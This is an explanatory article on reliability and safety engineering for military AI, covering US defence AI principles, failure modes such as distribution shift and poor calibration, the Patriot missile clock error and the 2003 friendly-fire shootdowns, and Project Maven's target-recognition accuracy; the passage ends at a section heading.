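# Reliability and safety engineering for military AI: how unintended consequences arise, and how they are detected and avoided

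## What unintended consequences are, and why engineers expect them from military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in imagery, steer uncrewed aircraft and boats, draft intelligence reports and recommend actions to commanders. Reliability and safety engineering for military AI is the work of finding out how such systems can fail or do harm, and of designing, testing and limiting them accordingly. The term AI covers both software whose rules programmers write by hand and machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which a panel of outside advisers submitted to the US Department of Defense in 2019, use the term just as broadly, because the department had by then fielded such software for 40 years. (The department, or the Pentagon for short, has also gone by the name Department of War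 since September 2025.)

An unintended consequence is an effect of a system in use that its designers and commanders did not intend, whether or not any component failed. The most serious kind is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The problem predates AI. The Board observed that people built bridges and handled chemicals long before civil and chemical engineering became disciplines, and that many unforeseen accidents followed. It also cited the success of US nuclear-powered warships, which had logged more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a harmful release of radioactivity.

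Machine learning makes that record hard to copy. In *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (2022), Johnson, a systems engineer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains why. Nobody writes a trained model's rules, so its designers cannot read them to find out what it will do. Its behaviour depends entirely on its training data and the situations it meets in operation. Large models can also behave in ways that nobody predicted from their parts.

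### Reliability, safety and hazard

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time to the first failure, reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). Safety is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. For example, a loaded gun with a live firing circuit, pointing at a crowded pier, is a hazard even if it never fires.

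A system can be reliable but unsafe. Suppose a gun turret is designed to fire at every vehicle with a certain heat signature and never misses one. It performs its specified function perfectly, but if some buses share that signature, it will reliably kill their passengers too. A system can also be unreliable but safe. A reconnaissance drone whose software prevents it from taking off one morning in three harms nobody while it sits on the ground. In war, whether inaction is safe depends on the system's job, since a missile defence that fails to fire leaves a ship's crew exposed.

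In a 2021 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Daniel Edwards simulated a ship's laser against swarms of drones and trained several models to predict whether a given firing rule would win or lose the fight. Johnson reports that for the rule "shoot the closest drone first", one model was right in 27 of 35 simulations and another in 30. The first model's eight errors were all predicted defeats that turned out to be victories. The second made only five errors, but two were predicted victories that ended in defeat, which is the error that gets a ship hit. Thirty-five simulations are far too few to rank the models, but they show that a single accuracy score can hide the errors that matter most for safety.

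AI software can also become less accurate after delivery, which a test on delivery day would not detect. In 2022, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) imagined software that recognises mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. If that rate drifts down to 98 per cent, errors rise from one in 10,000 to one in 50, each one mistaking a missile carrier for a civilian vehicle such as a passenger bus.

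Engineers usually define risk as the probability of an unwanted event combined with the severity of its consequences. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a research summary from the Naval Postgraduate School, objects that this practice assumes the probability stays constant over time, which does not match naval operations. The objection is a good one, because an enemy who discovers that a trick fools the software will use it again, making the failure more likely.

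### The "governable" and "reliable" principles

The Defense Innovation Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Pentagon adopted its own version of the five principles in February 2020. Reliability and governability relate most directly to unintended consequences.

In the Board's 2019 wording, a governable system fulfils its intended function while possessing "the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". The Board also wanted a means of "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" for deployed systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Under the wording adopted in 2020, which Johnson reproduces, a system should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and there should be a means to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that shows "unintended behavior".

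"Unintended consequences" is the wider phrase because it includes effects that hurt nobody. But the adopted text no longer states that disengagement may be automatic, and it drops the reference to escalation. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board warned that opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than leaders could find a way out of a crisis. It pointed to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a set threshold. Military counterparts might include caps on the force a system may use, separation of one AI cyber system from another, and layers of authorisation.

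Each of the four verbs in the principle implies a different piece of engineering:

- To detect trouble, a system needs some means of registering that it is misbehaving or has left its domain of use, meaning the conditions, tasks and places for which engineers designed and tested it.
- To avoid harm, it needs a design that keeps a fault from spreading, for instance by isolating the faulty part. The Board suggested that some systems should refer back to a human operator when they reach their limits and that others should halt.
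- To disengage is to break off an action under way, which requires a point at which somebody or something can still interrupt it.
- To deactivate is to switch the system off. That requires a working link or a built-in cut-off, and also a safe state, a condition which the system can enter after a fault and in which it does no further harm.

The principle does not guarantee that a commander can always recall a weapon. The Board chose its wording knowing that the Pentagon might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". It was firmer in saying that the Pentagon should not use a system if its full use may lead to unintended harmful outcomes.

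The Pentagon's use of "reliable" for AI sets a rule about testing. The Board asked that each system have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" and be tested for safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life. A good test result therefore supports using the system only within the domain where it was tested. If software has passed trials only over desert in summer, a commander who sends it to a snowbound forest is using it untested.

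The rule is hard to follow. The Board conceded that defining the domain "can be incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning in service, and that established test methods are insufficient for them. Predictive software may have no known right answer to check its output against. When several AI systems use one another's output, there are so many combinations that adequate testing "may in fact be impossible". The Board recommended simulation, new test designs and deliberate attempts to break the system, with more assurance where lives are at stake.

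CSET's complaint was different. The Pentagon had grouped safety, security and effectiveness under the word "reliable", although engineers verify each in a different way, and had left out the engineering meaning of the word, which is consistent performance over time. Probasco also criticized the absence of robustness, the ability to maintain performance when circumstances change. The Board's 2019 text included that word, but the 2020 text has "effectiveness" in its place. The substitution was unfortunate because AI systems fail mostly when conditions change.

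### How engineers expected failures to surface

Researchers with close ties to the US Navy tried to predict how AI would go wrong in service. Their predictions rest on invented scenarios, earlier literature and professional judgement.

In *AI Safety*, an action plan for the Navy, Lewis (2019) separated the risks of AI technology in general from those of particular military uses, such as autonomy and decision aids. CNA, the research organisation that published the plan, warned of civilian casualties, fratricide (attacks on one's own side) and accidental escalation. It expected the Navy to need industry and universities for the general technical risks, and to handle the mission-specific ones through its own experiments and research. It also criticised the Pentagon for taking more concrete steps on AI ethics than on AI safety.

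Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), five students at the Naval Postgraduate School advised by Johnson, went into much more detail in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. They studied software to help crews defend against aircraft and missiles. They divided an engagement into sensing the threat, communicating, engaging, and assessing whether the target has been destroyed, and listed 30 safety concerns across those steps. They then drew fault trees, which start from an accident, such as an enemy missile getting through, and work backwards to the hazards that allow it and the failures behind each hazard.

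One prediction was that the specification would be wrong or incomplete. Johnson's list of root causes includes a model that its developers optimised for the wrong objective. Cruz and colleagues describe a case in which a defence could fail without anything breaking. Enemy bombers launch cruise missiles at an airfield from beyond the range of local sensors. A strategic-level AI system directs the defence against the bombers, while a tactical-level system at the base gives priority to the missiles. Both recommendations make sense at their own level, but if nobody has specified what happens when they disagree, the attack may succeed while the defenders decide which to follow.

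Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. In the students' example, the AI on a destroyer has a record of many drone swarms, all apparently on harmless surveillance flights. A much smaller swarm approaches, the software does not classify it as a threat, and the drones attack. Cruz and colleagues also considered the opposite error, in which the ship fires on a harmless swarm. They wrote that this "may not pose an inherent safety concern" and worried mainly about retaliation. That judgement is too lenient, because firing on a harmless object is an unintended engagement and the next such object might have people in it.

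Poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is harder to notice. The students open their study with a short story in which a young officer's screen shows an inbound missile, identifies its target as an aircraft carrier with the figure "95%", and asks whether to engage. The number helps him only if such labels are correct about 95 times in 100. Johnson expected errors and gaps in operational data to make predictions uncertain, and she wanted software that estimates the uncertainty of its own outputs. Those estimates also need to be checked against outcomes.

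Interfaces between machines, and between machines and people, were another worry. A report that an interceptor has missed may arrive too late for a second shot. A crew facing several threats at once may receive conflicting messages about which are still active.

Johnson and CNA both warned that operators may rely on a system too much or ignore it. Relying on it too much leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cruz and colleagues focused more on operators who ignore the system. In their ballistic missile scenario, a crew distrusts the software's recommendation, follows its own procedures and loses time it cannot spare. Their opening story has a similar moral. An officer hesitates, and the system fires a laser without him and destroys the missile. But if the blip had been a friendly aircraft, the same design would have killed its crew, and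 Patriot missile batteries did shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Common-cause failure occurs when one flaw or condition makes several systems, or a system and its backup, fail together. The students' list of hazards that affect any computer system includes plausible sources, though they do not analyse them as common-cause failures. A power cut can take the AI offline and stop other systems from communicating directly. Corrupt data can cause errors in every program that uses the same source. A second copy of the same software does not protect against these failures.

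An adversary can cause many of these failures on purpose. Johnson lists hacking, jamming and false data as ways to do it. Cruz and colleagues imagine an enemy that flies small, harmless drone swarms past a ship until the software learns to treat them as harmless, then sends an armed swarm of the same size. This works only against a system that keeps learning in service. A model that engineers freeze before deployment is immune, at least until they retrain it on recordings made in service.

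Across the three scenarios, operational breakdowns and errors in AI programming were most common, and adversarial attack accounted for only a few of the failures. These counts come from scenarios that five students chose to examine, so they suggest where a designer should look first but don't predict how often each failure will happen at sea.

### The order of preference among safeguards

Safety engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard by design. If that is impossible, they add a safeguard that works without human help. Warnings are their third choice, and procedures and training are their last. This order reflects how much has to go right at the moment of danger. Once a hazard is removed, nobody has to respond to it. A safeguard has to function, someone has to notice a warning in time to act, and someone has to remember a procedure under fire.

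For example, an air-defence battery might fire on a friendly aircraft. Commanders could remove most of this risk by keeping the battery out of areas where friendly aircraft fly. A safeguard would be an interlock that blocks the launch whenever the target returns a friendly identification signal. A warning would be an alarm that alerts the crew when the target's identity is in doubt. The weakest remedy is a rule that the crew must double-check, reinforced by drills. Real programmes use several of these remedies at once, and the ranking matters most when managers are tempted to skip a costly remedy in favour of a cheap one ranked lower.

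Johnson sets out four strategies for AI that cover similar ground, though she does not rank them. For a learned model, "inherently safe design" means that its designers can understand it and have removed variables that have no causal link to the answer. "Safety reserves" are margins, which she seeks mainly through better checks on the training data. "Safe fail" covers human override and software that detects when its output is uncertain, alerts the operator and reverts to manual control. "Procedural safeguards" include audits, training and posted warnings.

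Machine learning makes the first strategy in the traditional order harder to apply. An engineer can remove a sharp edge from a drawing, but no drawing shows a trained model's faulty behaviour, and making the model easier to understand is only a step towards finding it. Engineers can still remove the model's power to do damage by withholding the authority to fire or by restricting where it operates. Cruz and colleagues mostly chose remedies that rank lower in the order. The main ones were time limits for the software's decisions, up-to-date operating procedures, careful programming before deployment, monthly refreshes of the training data and backup copies of it. These measures are sensible, but they all depend on people continuing to carry them out.

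Johnson put most of her hope in software that monitors itself, which is close to what "detection" means in the "governable" principle. But a monitor trained on the same data as the model it checks may miss the same errors, which is another case of common-cause failure. And when the monitor does detect a problem, handing control to a human is safe only if the human has time to use it. A crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds, so stopping to ask them for help would itself be a failure.

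## The Patriot missile system: a clock error in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's mobile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software followed hand-written rules and used no machine learning. Its record is still relevant to AI because the software classified radar tracks, could launch a missile without a further human decision, and left soldiers very little time to catch a mistake. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, counts Patriot among the weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding adds in *Machine Failing* (2024) that military AI will also reach soldiers as software, so accidents with older software are a sensible place to start.

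### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at it (Los Angeles Times, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, May 1991). The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base had been running for over 100 hours without a restart. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

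Patriot's radar first searches with its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be a moment later and marks out a region of air around that point, called the range gate. It then processes only the radar returns from inside the gate, and if the object appears there, treats it as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

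The system clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 0.1. Binary notation has no exact form for 0.1, just as decimal notation has none for one third: the digits run 0.000110011001100... without end. Patriot's registers, the small stores in which its computer did sums, held 24 bits, so the computer cut the number off. GAO's figures fit a cut after 23 binary places:

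- 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, of which the computer kept 838,860.
- The loss per tick is therefore 0.8 ÷ 2²³, or about 0.000000095 seconds.
- A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, which gives an error of about 0.343 seconds.

The times and distances in this table come from GAO. The percentages scale up a single observation from Israeli Patriot batteries, a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours.

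| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent. With a shift that large, a target that should be in the middle of the gate is at its edge. The battery at Dhahran had passed this point about 80 hours before the attack.

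The distances should be treated with caution because they imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, whereas GAO's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far outside the gate. GAO also does not explain how the computer came to compare times with unequal errors. It must have done so, because if every time in the calculation had carried the same error, the error would have cancelled when one time was subtracted from another.

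Shorter running times hid the fault. Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. Each restart set the clock back to zero. After four hours the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at that speed travels about nine metres in that time. A four-hour trial would not have revealed the fault, however often the Army repeated it. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in fixed positions, ran for longer and faced targets more than twice as fast, so earlier evidence of Patriot's reliability no longer applied.

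The Army had data on the problem two weeks before the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders did not use portable ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. But they never used the data to calculate how long a battery could safely run, although the calculation is simple (50 ÷ 2.5 = 20 hours). On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

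A crew that knew how long the system could run before the clock error became dangerous could have protected itself by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. Procedures are the weakest kind of safeguard, but crews could have used this one immediately, while the corrected software was not yet available.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s.

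The manufacturer had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded air where objects are much easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the engagement rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

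Crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 because Scuds, as ballistic missiles, left too little time for people to take part in each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but none were shot down, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning of trouble ahead. The Army later gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

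### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, lists many contributory factors and singles out none as decisive.

Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and would have been heading for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

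Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have corrected this error. A ground station sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They may have mattered less than this suggests, because if the aircraft's equipment had no power, it would probably not have replied in either mode.

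The identification check was also less independent than it looked. Patriot's software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so when the crew saw no reply, they were checking the classification against evidence that had helped produce it. One silent transponder therefore caused both the software and the check on it to fail, which is a common-cause failure.

The crew had few other ways to learn that they were wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. Planners had also set return routes for aircraft without considering the Patriot positions.

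The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified, which would include the missile's flight. The board said crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

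Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile. Hawley attributes the shootdown to the automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, described the operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". On either account, a crew that followed its training would have launched the missile or let the system launch it.

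### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

In early April a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false report to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending them only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the system already had a target, so the order had the effect of an order to fire. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a newer interceptor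 with its own seeker for the final approach. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where the software had sent it and instead destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

The standby rule was a reasonable precaution, but it created a new hazard by giving one command two meanings. Which meaning applied depended on a setting that the tactical director either did not know or did not remember under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unjust and attributed it to hindsight.

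### How often Patriot went wrong

Hawley's count of two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements is the better measure of Patriot's own errors. It agrees with the Defense Science Board, which reported nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in addition to the two friendly aircraft. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, but this includes one in which Patriot launched nothing and a US F-16 pilot attacked the battery after a Patriot radar had locked on to the aircraft.

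Two in 11 is a terrible rate, yet the Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine missiles were confirmed as intercepted and the ninth probably was, and none caused damage or loss of life. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were three million, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy once in a million observations would still do so about three times, and an error that rare is very hard to find in trials.

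### Trust and vigilance

Loss of vigilance, a different failure from automation bias, means noticing a problem late or not at all after a long time watching an uneventful screen. The general responsible for Patriot training asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley answered that people do this badly and that designers should not expect it of them. Operators who only supervise a machine lose track of the wider situation and need time to understand it again before they can intervene sensibly. Over the years they also lose the skill of doing the job by hand. After a long run of correct outputs, they come to see checking as a waste of effort. Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one, whatever the rules require about human control.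 He also came to doubt that anyone knows what training would be adequate for such a job.

His laboratory identified unwarranted reliance on the automation as a major contributor to the shootdowns. The Tornado case fits that description in part. The Patriot crew were paying attention, since they noticed the track and made the identification check. They trusted the system's classification, but they had been taught to, and they had almost no other information to check it against. A more sceptical crew in the same position might well have fired too. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director was mistaken about which mode his batteries were in, and therefore about what they would do next. Trusting the system less would not necessarily have prevented this mistake.

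Two shootdowns also cannot show how often crews trust Patriot too much, because nobody counted the times operators rightly trusted the system or overruled a false track. Hawley's stronger evidence is his 1992 paper, which described this pattern of failure. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley himself believes only that human factors specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make, not when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

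### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in the 1980s. It holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A tightly coupled system needs central control, but a complex one needs people on the spot who can use their own judgement, and these needs conflict.

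High reliability theory is more optimistic. It draws on the example of nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, whose crews do dangerous work with few accidents. Its supporters credit deferring to experienced operators, routinely learning from failures, and letting authority move up or down the hierarchy as needed.

Ding objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. He puts the main cause earlier, in the waterfall model of development, in which the buyer fixes the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. According to Ding, this produces awkward controls, leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and keeps known faults in place because they are too expensive to remove. Hawley told him that an insect landing on an early Patriot interface could have changed its settings.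 The Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money.

Normal accident theory fits Dhahran poorly, because officials understood the fault and had a correction before anybody died. Ding goes too far in also denying that a better organisation could have prevented the accident. The operators' data reached the programmers, who released a correction within five days. The Army mishandled the information, however. It did not tell crews how long they could run the system, and the software took ten days to arrive. Ding argues that the Army gave the upgrade too little priority, while the officials GAO interviewed blamed wartime transport. Neither explanation is about software development. Ding's theory does explain the original mismatch, in which programmers wrote the software for crews who would move every few hours.

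Several of the dangers behind the Tornado shootdown were already known, although the coincidence of a silent power failure, missing codes, missing radios and an unlucky flight path makes it look at first like a normal accident. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Ding's best evidence is that earlier operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which the Army neither corrected nor taught its operators about. He is less convincing when he attributes the identification failures to technology developed by Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The Board's public summary describes them as a shortfall reaching well beyond Patriot, and the transponder that failed was on a British aircraft. Changing how Raytheon wrote software would not have repaired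 the transponder or delivered the battery's radios.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the strongest evidence for normal accident theory, as Ding concedes. Interference, an ambiguous order and an interceptor with its own seeker combined in a way few people would have foreseen. But Patriot's design also contributed. Hawley criticises its automatic mode for being almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Commanders improvised with the launcher switch because the software gave them no better option.

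Ding also examines three cases that did not involve Patriot. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast altitude was changing, although an engineer with combat experience had pressed the contractor to include this. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker and ten sailors died, after the Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch-screen controls that crews disliked. By contrast, when the software that scheduled flights out of Kabul in 2021 began to fail, the Air Force team that had built it with constant feedback from users repaired it within 12 hours.

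These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how large its effect is. All four are American, and three were chosen because something had gone wrong. Flight-scheduling software is also a much easier test than a weapon with a minute to act. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, says that Patriot units fall short of being high reliability organisations, and names waterfall development as the hardest obstacle to remove, without choosing between these explanations.

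### What changed afterwards

After Dhahran, the Army installed the corrected software and ran an endurance test to look for other effects of long running times, a condition that earlier use had never exposed.

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and the commander who reviewed it added more. The most useful was to modify the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. Procedures for flying home without IFF already existed, but a crew could follow them only if they knew the equipment had failed. The commander also recommended that crews check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were being implemented.

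The Defense Science Board asked the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, share more information between air defence systems and give operators more control over Patriot's actions. It knew that giving operators more control would require new software, displays and training.

The most drastic remedy came during the war, when the Air Force responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. This protected friendly aircraft more reliably than any training could, but getting permission can take longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Hawley believed that the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

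By then the Army had added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and begun teaching operators how to question a classification. It had not made the training substantially longer, and its personnel system still reassigned soldiers before they became experts. Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the test script. ARI now argues that brittleness is a design problem rather than an operator problem, and it wants weapons certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Patriot's history suggests that certification would also have to govern how weapons are used later. The Army knew the limits of the automatic mode in 1984 and wrote them into its guidance, but it stopped following that guidance once the mode proved useful.

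## Target recognition software when conditions change: Project Maven and related trials

Patriot's software classified objects by hand-written rules. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which instead used machine learning to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. The project later produced the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that US forces used to plan strikes on Iran in 2026. Most of the public test results concern image recognition, which is only one part of that platform.

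### From pixels to a confidence score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one pixel. Image recognition software is usually a neural network, a program that processes the grid in layers. The first layer multiplies the numbers in small patches of the grid by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to larger patterns such as a row of wheels. During training, people supply images with the correct labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

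Nobody chooses which patterns a network learns, so it may learn ones that only happen to accompany the object. If every training picture of a missile launcher shows sand, the network may respond partly to the sand. In Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Neil Rowe imagines software that labels a truck as military because of its colour and size. A person would notice the licence plate or maker's logo that marks it as a commercial model.

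The last layer gives each possible label a raw score, z. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose an image scores 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "launcher" gets 54.6 ÷ 58.3, and the screen shows "launcher, 94%". This number only compares the labels the software has, so it may be badly calibrated. If the image shows a combine harvester and the software has no label for one, the shares still add up to 100%, and "launcher" may still get most of that total. Some recognisers score each label separately and show nothing below a threshold, but they can also give a high score to a kind of object that was not in their training data.

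Distribution shift, when images differ from those used in training, can make both the label and the confidence score unreliable. Snow covers wheels and outlines, and fog reduces contrast. An image taken from directly overhead shows a launcher's roof instead of its side. Camouflage hides the patterns the network has learned, and a decoy reproduces them where there is no launcher. The confidence score may stay high in all these cases because ordinary training does not teach a network to lower its scores for unfamiliar images.

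Training on varied images does not fully solve the problem. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but keep adjusting it based on trials in temperate Europe. It may then do worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. Maven has made a similar move, from the deserts of earlier American wars to the South China Sea, as its historian Katrina Manson discussed with The Wire China.

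### What trials have found

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

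Simpson blamed the training data but did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. His figures were approximate, and he did not say how many images were used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the poor performance. Even so, the test shows that a confidence score can be useless when an operator needs it.

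The published figures for Maven are also poor. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, Air Force Times, 2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and they do not separate objects that Maven missed from objects it mislabelled. Livingstone gives no bad-weather figure for the analysts, who would also have struggled in those conditions.

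Inaccurate target recognition software can still be useful. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, recounts that special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Later, during a raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. At that time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. A false detection only made the screeners look again, which was worth doing to find a hidden person, but the same error rate would be intolerable if each detection led to a strike.

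The software's other attraction is speed. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, notes that algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

The 2024 test results for Maven's image recognition are the most recent available to the public, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site. The article says nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap with human analysts has since closed, widened or reversed. Commercial AI has improved quickly since 2024, so Maven may have improved too.

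The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns other tasks. In 2025 the Air Force tested AI planning aids that propose courses of action. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example of an error in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that people find subtle errors like this harder to catch than absurd ones. In Ukraine, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, estimated to Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is one manufacturer's impression and does not come from a controlled trial.

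### Why most alarms can be false

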